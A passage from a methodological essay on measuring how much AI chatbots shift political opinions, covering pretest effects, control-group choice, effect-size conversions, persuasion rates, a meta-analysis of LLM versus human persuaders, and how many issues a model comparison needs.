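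Researchers sometimes go further and give each participant both the treatment and the control condition, in random order. Liu and Zhang show that pooling the two periods gives the true effect plus half of the "carryover gap", the average influence of a first-period control condition on second-period answers minus that of a first-period treatment. This makes the design risky for measuring persuasion. If a persuasive chat on an issue still has its full effect when the person answers again after a control chat, and a control chat has no lasting effect, the pooled estimate is half the true effect.

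### When the chatbot knows the pretest answer

Jordan and colleagues' experiments used brief information or a change of wording, so it is unclear whether their results carry over to a ten-minute conversation. A longer exchange gives people more reasons to abandon their first answer, but they may also be asked to defend it. In a sample conversation that Chen and colleagues published from their first experiment, the chatbot opens by asking for the participant's initial thoughts on in-state tuition, and the participant replies with a clear no. This person would have taken a position before hearing the arguments even without a pretest.

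In Study 2, the pretest answer also determined which instructions the chatbot received, because Chen and colleagues wrote separate prompts for supporters and opponents. A standard Solomon design therefore couldn't isolate the effect of asking the pretest question. If the treatment effect were larger with a pretest, it could be because the question influenced participants or because their answers helped the chatbot.

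An experiment could separate these explanations by having the chatbot argue the same side with everyone and randomly assigning participants to one of three versions of the persuasive conversation. One group would skip the pretest, a second would take it without the chatbot receiving their answers, and a third would take it and have their answers given to the chatbot. The first two groups would differ only in whether people answered the question, and the last two only in whether the chatbot received the answers. Each version needs its own control group, which takes the pretest only if that version includes it, in case the question alone shifts opinions.

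### When the effect depends on the starting opinion

The usual regression with a pretest estimates one effect for everybody. If people who start out opposed move further than people who start out in favour, researchers can add an interaction between the treatment and the pretest. The effect on people with a pretest score of x is then:

Effect(x) = τ + γ(x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average pretest score, τ is the message's effect on someone who starts at that average, and γ is the change in the effect for each extra point on the pretest. If τ is 10 points, x̄ is 50 and γ is −0.1, someone who starts at 20 moves 13 points and someone who starts at 80 moves 7. The average effect in this sample is 10 points, but in a population that averaged 70 on the pretest it would be 8.

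Estimating γ requires a control group, because regression to the mean makes a plot of change against starting opinion slope downwards in every group, even without persuasion. Only a difference between the slopes in the treatment and control groups is evidence that the effect varies with starting opinion, and a ceiling effect could also cause that difference.

Dalmiere and colleagues found such a difference between their five groups and, after seeing the results, added a regression with interactions. They centred the pretest at its average, as in the formula above, and calculated p-values with a resampling method that allows for unequal variances. Compared with neutral text, the interaction was −0.26 for the most heavily trained version of the smaller model and −0.16 for GPT-4, so both did relatively worse among people who started with higher scores.

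The method is sound, but the effects reported for particular starting opinions can't be right. They show GPT-4 beating neutral text by 0.10 points among people with low pretest scores and by 0.15 among those with high scores. The interaction is negative, so GPT-4's advantage should shrink as pretest scores rise. An advantage at both levels also conflicts with the average changes, which were almost identical in the GPT-4 and neutral-text groups.

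The regression also used each person's average pretest score across all ten issues. Someone who strongly agrees with five statements and strongly disagrees with five gets the same score as someone who is neutral on everything, although their opinions are very different. To find out whether the effect depends on the starting opinion, researchers should analyse the ten answers separately, pair each with the pretest on the same issue, and account for how answers from one person, or about one issue, tend to be alike. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that a model with separate terms for the issues might have suited their data better.

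In a large randomized experiment, ordinary regression with a pretest still comes close to the message's average effect on the participants, even if that effect depends on their initial opinions and the slopes therefore differ between groups.

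## What should the control group do?

A control group that answers the same questions as the persuasion group cancels out regression to the mean, whatever its members do in between. But the size of the estimated effect depends heavily on what they do. They may receive no message, watch an unrelated video, chat with an AI about holidays, read a short text, talk to a human persuader, or hear an AI argue the opposite case.

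Suppose an AI argues for a policy with a thousand people whose support averages 50 on a 0 to 100 scale, and their average afterwards is 62. The researchers randomly assign a thousand similar people to each of six other conditions:

| Comparison condition | Average afterwards | Effect of the AI | What the difference captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 12 | Having the conversation at all |
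| Unrelated video | 51 | 11 | The conversation instead of a neutral pastime |
| Unrelated AI chat | 52 | 10 | Talking to an AI about this issue instead of another subject |
| Short AI text for the policy | 58 | 4 | A conversation instead of a text |
| Human arguing for the policy | 56 | 6 | An AI instead of a person |
| AI arguing against the policy | 42 | 20 | One side's AI instead of the other's |

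All six effects are correct, and all six use the same treatment group. A press release could truthfully report 4 points or 20.

A percentage comparison of two effects depends on the control group, because both effects are measured against it. With either control, the conversation moved people 4 points further than the text. Relative to the unrelated chat, the text had an effect of 6 points and the conversation 10, so the conversation was 67% more persuasive. Relative to no message, the effects were 8 and 12 points, so the conversation was 50% more persuasive.

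No control condition suits every question. But even a study designed mainly to compare an AI with a text or a person should include a neutral group, preferably one that chats with an AI, so that readers can compare the study's effects with those of other studies.

### No message or an unrelated video

A control group that receives no message comes closest to showing how opinion would differ if the conversation had never taken place, which is what a regulator might want to know. If the survey has a pretest, though, this group answers the same question twice in quick succession, while the other participants answer it again several minutes later. People in the control group may remember their first answers better and have less time to reconsider them.

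The control group can watch an unrelated video for some of the time that the treatment group spends chatting. In the first of Chen and colleagues' two experiments on frontier models, with 12,988 participants, the placebo video lasted 30 seconds, whereas a chat could last up to 500 seconds. The video group therefore did much less than the chat group, and did not type or interact with an AI. Final answers were missing for 0.25% of the placebo group and for 1.4% to 2.0% of those who talked to a chatbot, depending on the chatbot. These rates are too low to matter much here, but a longer chat could widen the gap.

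The same experiment accidentally included something close to a no-message condition. A video arguing against a higher minimum wage displayed as a blank page, and Chen and colleagues moved the people who saw it into the placebo group. This did not undermine randomization, because the blank page was assigned at random, but it made the placebo group a mixture of two conditions. Comparing average opinions in those two conditions would help check whether the unrelated video itself affected opinions.

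### An unrelated conversation with an AI

When the control group also chats with an AI, both groups type messages, wait for replies and form an impression of the AI. This was especially important in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) because half of the topics concerned chatbots themselves. *DeliberationBench* tested whether talking to an LLM shifts opinions in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers policy questions, studies balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the policy questions again.

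The 4,088 US participants gave their opinions on proposals from one of 12 topics before and after talking to one of six LLMs. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the LLM, and the rest talked to it about travel. Six of the topics covered questions such as how human-like chatbots should be and which sources they should use. Talking to a friendly chatbot about travel may well change how someone answers such questions. If the control group had watched a video instead, the researchers would have counted that change as an effect of discussing the topic.

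Among people who discussed their topic, average shifts on the proposals were associated with those in the earlier Deliberative Polls, both for US politics (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01). Neither association was significant in the travel group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issue itself produced the pattern.

That may be right, but the travel group was only a third as large, so its average shifts were about 1.7 times as noisy. Finding a significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ. For example, polarization increased significantly after the discussions, with people's opinions more spread out than before, but the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07).

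A control group is also needed to interpret how much individuals moved. On a 0 to 10 scale, the average absolute change in participants' answers was 0.94 points on political questions and 1.30 on questions about chatbots. If each answer contained random error with an SD of 1 point, two answers from the same person would differ by about 1.1 points on average even if nobody changed their mind.

A control group that chats about travel has no reason to spend ten minutes thinking about ranked-choice voting, so some of the measured effect could come from treated participants' own reflection rather than from the AI. To separate the two, researchers could ask another group to write about the issue on their own.

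### A text by the same AI

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested whether conversation is more persuasive than a static message. In two of their three experiments with UK adults, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an LLM instead of talking to one. On a 0 to 100 scale, conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 pp (41%) further than GPT-4o's message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 pp (52%).

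The researchers did not use the control group to estimate the differences in percentage points, since they could compare the two posttest averages directly. The differences expressed as percentages, however, require a neutral baseline, and they imply that each static message moved opinions by about 7 percentage points and each conversation by about 10.

The conversations were also much longer than the messages. They averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, where the median chat also had 7 turns, the chatbot wrote a median of 614 words. A chatbot that writes that much can make more arguments, as well as answer the participant's objections.

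Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that the amount of content matters: across prompts, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. At that rate, ten extra claims would account for the whole advantage of GPT-4o's conversations over its message. This is a rough illustration, because the prompts differed in other ways and the same rate may not apply to static text. The 41% and 52% figures are best read as the advantage of a nine-minute exchange over a one-minute text.

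To isolate the effect of interaction, a study could have each participant in a comparison group read the transcript of another participant's conversation. They would see the same arguments at the same length, but the AI would have been responding to someone else. A long static text would be simpler, but it would lack the other person's questions and objections.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages encouraging people to think through an issue by interacting with an LLM were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues contrast their result with those of smaller studies, including this one. A smaller study could easily miss a difference of 3 points, so the two findings need not conflict. The interactions may also have differed in length or content.

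### Human persuaders and campaign videos

Comparing an AI with a human shows whether the AI persuades better than the person who would otherwise do the job. Here too, the two can differ in several ways at once. In the experiments with debaters, for example, the AI also wrote faster than the humans.

Chen and colleagues used campaign videos as their benchmark. For immigration, they randomly assigned participants to watch a placebo video, watch a 43-second video of a human advocate, or talk to a chatbot. Compared with the placebo, the advocate raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

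This is a fair comparison of two things a campaign might use, but it doesn't show that an AI argues better than a person. The median chatbot's 614 words would take about four minutes to read aloud, nearly six times the length of the video. Participants were also paid to sit through either one, and a single video can't represent campaign advertising in general.

Chen and colleagues used a blank page as the control in their minimum wage experiment, so they had no human persuasion condition to compare with the chatbots. They took the comparison from an earlier experiment of their own, in which a campaign video raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 9.7 percentage points. When they reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones on ten characteristics, that estimate fell to 5.9 points. The chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, so the reweighting nearly doubled their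 lead over the video, from 3.9 to 7.7 points.

That is a surprisingly large change for two samples that were fairly similar. Average age, for example, was 41.0 in the earlier experiment and 39.7 in the new one, and average support for in-state tuition was 2.60 and 2.80 on a five-point scale. The standard error also halved, from 0.016 to 0.008, although weighting people unequally usually makes an estimate less precise. The chatbots outperform the video with either figure, but it is uncertain by how much.

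Chen and colleagues did not include a human condition in their second experiment, reasoning that older models had already beaten the videos and that good estimates for humans were available. Their claim that newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 outperform campaign advertisements therefore depends on comparing results across experiments.

### An AI arguing for the other side

Election studies can randomly assign voters to talk with AIs that support rival candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports three such experiments, conducted before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for one candidate) to 100 (strongly for the other) before and after the conversation. None of the experiments had a neutral group.

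| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Harris and Trump | Carney and Poilievre | Trzaskowski and Nawrocki |
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Gap between the two AI groups, in scale points (95% confidence interval) | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Gap when the AIs avoided facts and evidence | Not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |

In the Canadian experiment, people who talked to the pro-Poilievre AI ended up 10 points closer to Poilievre than people who talked to the pro-Carney AI. If the two AIs were equally persuasive, each moved people about 5 points compared with a neutral chat. But one could have moved them 8 points and the other 2, and we can't tell from this experiment which happened. The 10 points are therefore not comparable with the 13.9 points from the experiments with debaters, where the control group chatted about something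 neutral.

Lin and colleagues also report changes from before to after the conversation, which are often smaller than the differences between the two AIs. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher with the pro-Harris AI than with the pro-Trump AI, while the pro-Harris AI raised that share by 2.1 points from before to after the conversation. In Canada, the corresponding figures for the pro-Poilievre AI were 9.8 and 7.2 points.

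404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reported another pair of numbers for the US experiment, with the pro-Harris AI moving likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and the pro-Trump AI moving likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. These are probably also changes from before to after the conversation, because Lin and colleagues tested such changes within groups after comparing the AIs.

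If so, regression to the mean could have contributed. Perhaps Trump supporters would have drifted a point towards the middle after any conversation, and the pro-Trump AI prevented this among those who talked to it. The 2.9-point gap between the AIs would still be an effect of talking to one instead of the other. But without a neutral group, we can't tell how much of the 3.9 points the pro-Harris AI caused.

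This also complicates the claim, which Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* repeats, that the chatbots' effects were roughly four times those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Experiments on advertisements normally compare viewers with people who saw no political advertisement, which is different from measuring a before-and-after change among one candidate's supporters. Chen and colleagues also object that the advertising experiments had different participants and settings. In the peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee nevertheless counted the comparison among the paper's strengths because it put the results in context.

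Science in Poland also reports that the effect in Canada was nearly three times as large as in the US. Half of the US conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, but the Canadian ones were about policy. In the US conversations about policy, the gap between the two AIs was about 3.8 points, so the Canadian gap was about 2.6 times as large.

Lin and colleagues did use a control AI in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, and their starting opinion determined which AIs they could talk to. Among the 99 people who started below 20, those who talked to an AI that argued for the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive than those who talked to the control AI. Among the 209 who started above 80, an AI that argued against the measure lowered support by 5.6 points compared with the control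 AI.

The 193 people in between talked to an AI on one side or the other, and the gap between these two groups was 22.7 points. This doesn't necessarily mean that people without strong views were the easiest to persuade, because the gap combines the effects of both AIs. If the two AIs were equally effective, each moved people by about 11 points, which is less than the estimate for the strong opponents.

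## How large is an effect, and can studies be compared?

In the Massachusetts experiment, the AI moved strong opponents of the ballot measure by 14.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale. In the immigration experiment, chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points. In the second petition experiment, support rose by 0.15 standard deviations. These results can't be ranked directly because each is in a different unit. Converting between the units requires information about the spread of opinions, which studies often leave out.

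### One result in several units

Suppose 500 people talk to an AI that argues for a policy, and another 500 talk to an AI about gardening. Afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, support for the policy averages 50 in the first group and 40 in the second. In both groups the answers roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, and anyone who scores above 50 counts as a supporter.

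The raw effect is the difference between the averages, 10 points. Cohen's d divides it by the SD of the answers:

d = (M_T − M_C) / SD_pooled = (50 − 40) / 25 = 0.40

M_T and M_C are the averages of the persuasion (treatment) and control groups. SD_pooled combines the spread within the two groups, whose sizes are n_T and n_C and whose SDs are s_T and s_C:

SD_pooled = √{[(n_T − 1)s_T² + (n_C − 1)s_C²] / (n_T + n_C − 2)}

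In small samples d tends to come out slightly too large. Hedges' g corrects for this, using the total number of people N:

g = d × [1 − 3 / (4N − 9)]

With 1,000 people, g still rounds to 0.40. With 20 people it would be 0.38.

Other metrics count supporters. Under the bell curve, 34.5% of the control group and 50% of the persuasion group score above 50, so the share of supporters rises by 15.5 percentage points. The odds ratio compares the odds of being a supporter in the two groups, where p_T and p_C are the shares of supporters:

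OR = [p_T / (1 − p_T)] / [p_C / (1 − p_C)] = (0.500 / 0.500) / (0.345 / 0.655) = 1.90

The odds are 90% higher in the persuasion group, but the number of supporters is 45% higher. Readers who mistake odds for probabilities will think the AI persuaded twice as many people as it did.

The number of people who change sides depends on how many stood just below the midpoint. Here the same 10-point shift happens in three invented populations:

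| Opinions in the control group | Average and SD | Supporters, control → persuasion | Change in share | d | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spread | 40, 25 | 34.5% → 50.0% | 15.5 pp | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Bunched just below the midpoint | 45, 5 | 15.9% → 84.1% | 68.3 pp | 2.0 | 28 |
| Bunched far below the midpoint | 20, 10 | 0.1% → 2.3% | 2.1 pp | 1.0 | 17 |

The second population might be answering a question they have never thought about, and the third might be responding to a policy almost everyone dislikes. In the third, the AI's effect has an odds ratio of 17 and a large d, but only two people in a hundred change sides.

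To combine yes-or-no outcomes with scales, researchers often use an approximate conversion, d ≈ ln(OR) × √3/π. It gives 0.35 for the widely spread population, fairly close to the true 0.40, but 1.57 instead of 1.0 for the third population. The conversion is least reliable when almost everybody is on one side.

### The persuasion rate

A message cannot win over people who already agree with it. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan allowed for this in 2007, in a study of whether watching Fox News made people vote Republican. Their persuasion rate is:

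f = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message asks, e_T and e_C are the shares who actually receive the message, and y_0 is the share who would do it without the message. In the invented experiment everyone in the treatment group talks to the persuading AI and nobody in the control group does, so e_T − e_C is 1 and y_0 is the control group's 34.5%. The persuasion rate is 15.5 / 65.5, or 24%. It is 81% and 2% for the other two populations in the table.

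*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) distinguishes this forward rate from a backward rate, the share of supporters in the persuasion group who would not have been supporters without the message. In the invented experiment, the backward rate is 15.5 / 50, or 31%.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the true persuasion rate as the probability that someone acts after receiving the message, given that they would not act without it. With full exposure, the formula recovers this probability only if the message never dissuades anyone who would otherwise have acted. If the AI won over 20 people in every hundred and lost 4.5, the net gain would still be 15.5 and the formula would give 24%, but the true rate would be 20 of the 65.5 who would not act without the message, or 31%. Such losses may be rare. In 20 experiments, Coppock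 (2016) found no sign that messages backfired in any subgroup defined by demographics or prior attitudes, although a subgroup's average can hide individuals who moved away from the message's position.

Outside a survey experiment, the persuasion rate depends heavily on how many people received the message. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, gives a rate of 0.94%, but the same calculation yields 9.45% if the rhetoric reached only a tenth as many people.

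The usual shortcut of using the control group's share for y_0 can produce impossible rates. Suppose a free newspaper subscription raises support for a party from 60% to 66%, and one person in ten reads the paper because of the offer. The formula gives (0.06 / 0.10) / 0.40, or 150%. This can happen if the new readers started out less favourable to the party than everyone else. Jun and Lee recommend starting from a lower bound that needs no data on exposure, (y_T − y_C) / (1 − y_C), which is 15% here.

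### Which standard deviation?

Cohen's d looks like a common currency, but researchers can divide the same 10 points by several different SDs. Suppose pretest and posttest correlate at 0.8:

| The 10 points divided by | SD | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|
| SD of posttest scores | 25.0 | 0.40 |
| SD of changes from pretest to posttest | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| SD left over after adjusting for the pretest | 15.0 | 0.67 |
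| SD of posttest scores in a sample with similar opinions | 10.0 | 1.00 |

The SD of the changes is SD × √[2(1 − r)], where r is the correlation between pretest and posttest scores. The more stable people's opinions are, the smaller this SD and the larger the standardized effect. At r = 0.9, the standardized effect would be 0.89, more than twice the figure based on posttest scores, although the AI changed people's opinions by the same amount.

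A meta-analysis can include the value in the third row without anyone noticing. When a paper omits its SDs, researchers often calculate d from the t statistic, using d = t × √(1/n_T + 1/n_C). If that t comes from a regression with the pretest as a covariate, the result is 0.67 instead of 0.40.

A narrow sample also inflates d. A study that recruits only committed opponents, or only students at one university, will find less variation in opinion than a national survey would, so the same shift is a larger fraction of the standard deviation. Random error in the answers lowers d by widening the spread. When studies use the same 0 to 100 question, it is therefore usually better to compare the raw differences in points than to compare d.

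### Ceiling effects and the choice of participants

Raw point changes are also hard to compare, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5. Suppose an AI moves everybody a fifth of the way from their starting opinion to 100. People who start at 20 gain 16 points, people at 50 gain 10 and people at 80 gain 4. A study with equal numbers of each would find an average gain of 10 points, while a study of only those who start at 20 would find 16. If answers have an SD of 25 in the first study but 10 in the second, d rises from 0.4 to 1.6. Someone who saw only the d values might think the second study tested an AI four times as persuasive, though both tested the same one.

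Dividing each person's gain by the room they had left on the scale would make the two studies agree in this example. But it gives great weight to small movements near the top, where a rise from 95 to 97 out of 100 counts as 40% of the available room.

Starting opinion also affects comparisons between persuaders. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper on debaters and canvassers, reports that AI's lead over humans was 8.7 pp on the 0 to 100 scale at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and 3.7 pp at the 75th. A study of sceptics would therefore show a much larger AI lead than a study of sympathizers, even with the same AI and the same human persuaders.

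A ceiling effect could explain the whole difference. If AI and humans each moved people a fixed fraction of the distance to 100, AI's lead would shrink in proportion to that distance. A lead of 8.7 would fall to 3.7 if the two percentiles were at about 30 and 70 on the scale, because the distance would fall from 70 points to 30. This could happen even if nobody reached 100, as long as people were harder to move near the top of the scale than in the middle.

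Another possibility is that AI's main advantage, its supply of information, is worth less to people who already know the case for the policy. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this, as AI's lead was 7.0 pp among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 pp among those who knew more. Coppock also found that people seem to form a weighted average of their prior view and the new information, so those furthest from the message's position should move most. If that position is near 100, the resulting pattern would be almost the same as a ceiling effect.

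Differences between issues may also explain why AI's lead appears to depend on people's starting opinions. The lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points across the ten policy stances. If people tended to start out opposed to the stances on which AI had its largest leads, this pattern would appear even if starting opinion made no difference within each issue.

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) makes the stronger claim that persuasive information moves everyone in the same direction by about the same amount. If that held for both AI and human persuaders, AI's lead should be similar at both percentiles, and a drop from 8.7 to 3.7 would point to the scale or the mix of issues. Researchers could test the ceiling explanation by adding questions that even supporters find demanding, such as whether they would pay higher taxes for the policy. If AI's lead among supporters stayed small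 on those questions, a ceiling would be a less likely explanation.

### What the 2025 meta-analysis can support

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. None of the studies reported a standardized effect, so they calculated Hedges' g for each of the 12 comparisons from averages, SDs or test statistics. The pooled estimate was 0.02 in favour of LLMs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

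The meta-analysis used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. Each estimate's weight is 1 / (v + τ²), where v is its sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the true effects. About 76% of the variation between the estimates (I²) reflected real differences rather than chance. With this much variation, a comparison with 4,511 participants gets only about twice the weight of one with 300.

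I² does not show how far apart the true effects are. A prediction interval does, by giving the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall:

g ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the pooled estimate and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of estimates. The paper doesn't report a prediction interval, but its sample sizes and I² imply a τ of about 0.10 if each comparison had two equal-sized groups. The 95% prediction interval then runs from about −0.21 to 0.26. On a scale with an SD of 25 points, the next study could plausibly find anything from humans ahead by 5 points to AI ahead by 6.

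The pooled result therefore suggests that neither AI nor humans had a consistent advantage across these early experiments, but it doesn't show that they are equally persuasive. The average covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and humans who ranged from quiz partners to a speaker on video. It also combines measures of attitudes and behaviour with ratings of the messages themselves.

Hölbling and colleagues also tried to explain the variation with a regression on the type of model, the subject and the format. It accounted for 82% of the variation, and conversations did better than static messages by 0.49 SD. But the regression estimated six coefficients from 12 data points. All the GPT-3 comparisons used static messages and all the Claude comparisons used conversations, so the estimate for conversation depends on the GPT-4 comparisons. Those came from two studies, one for each format,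 on different subjects. The regression also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models. The researchers warn of overfitting, which means fitting the regression to chance patterns in the data.

The estimate also depends on which studies are included. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, pooled eight studies with 20,184 participants and found a g of 0.01. When Hölbling and colleagues kept only the nine comparisons from peer-reviewed papers, the estimate was 0.05. All three estimates are close to zero, which supports a near-zero average effect but does not show how much effects vary between studies.

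The search for studies ended on 22 May 2025, so it missed the experiments with debaters and canvassers and the comparison of newer models with campaign videos. If opinions in the canvasser experiment had an SD of 25 to 30 points, AI's lead of 5.9 points would be 0.20 to 0.24 SD, near the top of the prediction interval. The election experiments by Lin and colleagues would not have qualified, because they had no human persuaders. An older experiment with more participants than all seven included studies combined is also absent. In that experiment, reported in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, 25,982 US adults in spring 2024 read a message by one of 24 language models, a message by human researchers, or no message.

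### What a study needs to publish

Hölbling and colleagues excluded four otherwise suitable papers because they lacked the necessary statistics, and writing to the authors did not produce enough information. A short table in each paper would have prevented this:

| Figures to publish | What others can do with them |
|---|---|
| Average, SD and number of people at pretest and posttest, for every condition | Calculate the raw effect, d and g |
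| Correlation between pretest and posttest | Convert between SDs of scores and SDs of changes |
| Full distribution of answers, for every condition | Calculate shares, odds ratios and persuasion rates, and check for ceiling effects |
| Numbers assigned, exposed to the message and included in the analysis | Allow for incomplete exposure and dropout |
| Effects at several starting opinions, and any rule that excluded people for theirs | Compare studies with different mixes of supporters and opponents |
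| Standard error of every comparison | Weight the study correctly in a meta-analysis |

These figures should appear with the exact wording of the questions, because ten points on one question may not mean the same as ten points on another.

Publishing each participant's answers is better still, because others can then choose their own cut-off, SD or subgroup. Hackenburg and colleagues have put enough data online to reproduce all their reported results. They withhold all but 24 of the transcripts, which often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model, but the conversions above don't require transcripts.

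## How many issues and participants does a comparison of models need?

Two teams could publish all of these figures and still disagree about which of two chatbots is more persuasive, because one team asked about immigration and the other about bus fares. Recruiting more people would make each team more certain about its own issue without settling the disagreement.

### Issues are a sample too

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for testing people on a small set of words and drawing conclusions about language in general. Their statistics allowed for differences between people but not between words. Clark called this the fixed-effect fallacy, since the analysis treats the tested words as fixed, as if no others existed. Gary Wells and Paul Windschitl made a similar complaint about social psychology in 1999. If an experiment on reactions to men and women shows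 participants only one man and one woman, the result may have more to do with those two people than with gender. The remedy is stimulus sampling, which means using many examples of each category.

In persuasion experiments, issues take the place of Clark's words. Suppose an AI's true effect varies across issues with an SD of t points. Researchers pick k issues at random and divide N participants evenly between the issues, and between persuasion and control. As an estimate for all issues of this kind, the average effect has a standard error of:

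SE = √(t²/k + 4s²/N)

Here s is the SD of the posttest answers after adjusting for the pretest. Adding participants shrinks the second term but not the first, so the standard error can never fall below t/√k. The table assumes t = 5 points and s = 16.8 points.

| Issues | Standard error with 2,000 people | Standard error with 20,000 people | Lower limit, t/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
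| 2 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 700 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Two thousand people spread over ten issues give a better estimate of the average difference between models than 20,000 people spread over two. Spreading the same number of people over more issues does not make the average less precise, although it makes the estimate for any single issue very noisy.

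In *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024) recommend drawing issues at random from a defined population, as pollsters do with people. They drew 48 policies from a database of opinion polls and tested how far people's views move when they learn which party supports a policy. The size of the effect varied considerably between policies. *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, by Clifford and Rainey, describes two ways to analyse such data.

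*The Limits and Strengths of Single-Topic Experiments* uses the data on party cues to estimate how often a study of one policy would capture the average effect across policies. With 1,000 participants and a policy chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval contains that average only 72% of the time. With 3,000 participants, this falls to 51%, because the interval narrows around the effect on the one policy tested. Researchers sometimes choose a topic because they expect a large effect. If the effect on that topic is one SD above average, the interval from 1,000 participants contains the average effect 67% of the time, and almost all the intervals that miss it are too high.

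In a comparison of two models, t is the SD of the gap between their effects, not of the effects themselves. If people are easy to persuade on an issue, that raises both models' effects but doesn't change the gap. There is a lot of evidence on how much such gaps vary between styles of message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. The better option's average advantage was typically a correlation of about 0.10, which is roughly 0.2 SD, or between 5 and 6 points if answers have an SD of 28.

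The 95% prediction intervals included both positive and negative values, so the message style that is more persuasive on average may well be less persuasive in the next study. This remained true when O'Keefe and Hoeken looked only at studies that shared particular conditions. Differences between AI models could be more stable than differences between message styles, but a study of one or two issues can't show that they are.

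### Two issues or seven hundred

Chen and colleagues used only two issues. In their second experiment, where the chatbot argued against each participant's starting opinion, that gives four separate comparisons. The figures are effects on the yes-or-no outcome, in percentage points:

| Chatbot's position | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition | 31.4 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 19.1 |
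| Against in-state tuition | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| For a $15 minimum wage | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 |
| Pooled effect (standard error) | 18.7 (5.1) | 15.6 (2.9) | 14.7 (4.2) | 11.8 (3.0) |

Chen and colleagues estimated that Claude's true effects vary across such comparisons with an SD of about 10 points. With four comparisons, t/√k is 10/√4 = 5 points, so nearly all of Claude's standard error of 5.1 points comes from the small number of issues and positions. Ten times as many participants would barely have reduced the standard error. The team had planned a fixed-effect analysis, which ignores this variation. It would have given Claude a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is correct for these four comparisons but far too small for a claim about political persuasion in general.

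The ranking is more certain than these standard errors suggest, because Claude tended to do well where the other models also did well. Claude led Grok 4 in all four comparisons, by between 2.2 and 12.3 points. The average lead was 6.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.1 based on how much the four leads differ. Its average lead over GPT-5 was 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.2, so GPT-5 could easily be its equal on other issues. Both of these standard errors understate the uncertainty, because the four comparisons cover only two issues, which were hand-picked rather than chosen at random.

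Hackenburg and colleagues used 707 issue stances in their experiments on conversations and static messages. They chose the first ten from polls by the company YouGov. These ten covered different areas of policy, balanced liberal and conservative positions, and had moderate public support, which avoids ceiling effects. For the other conversations they assembled a much larger set:

1. They collected 611 topics from YouGov's website. GPT-4o removed those that were irrelevant to current UK politics, too specific to the UK or about individual people, which left 384.
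2. They listed 15 major policy areas. GPT-4o divided each into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative stances on each sub-topic, 360 in total.
3. They read through the resulting 744 stances and removed unclear, irrelevant or awkward ones, which left 697.

Study 2 had 27,605 participants and roughly 700 issues, or about 40 participants per issue. That is far too few to estimate how persuadable people are on any one issue, but with so many issues, the choice of issues adds only 0.2 points of error to the average if t, the standard deviation of the effect across issues, is 5 points.

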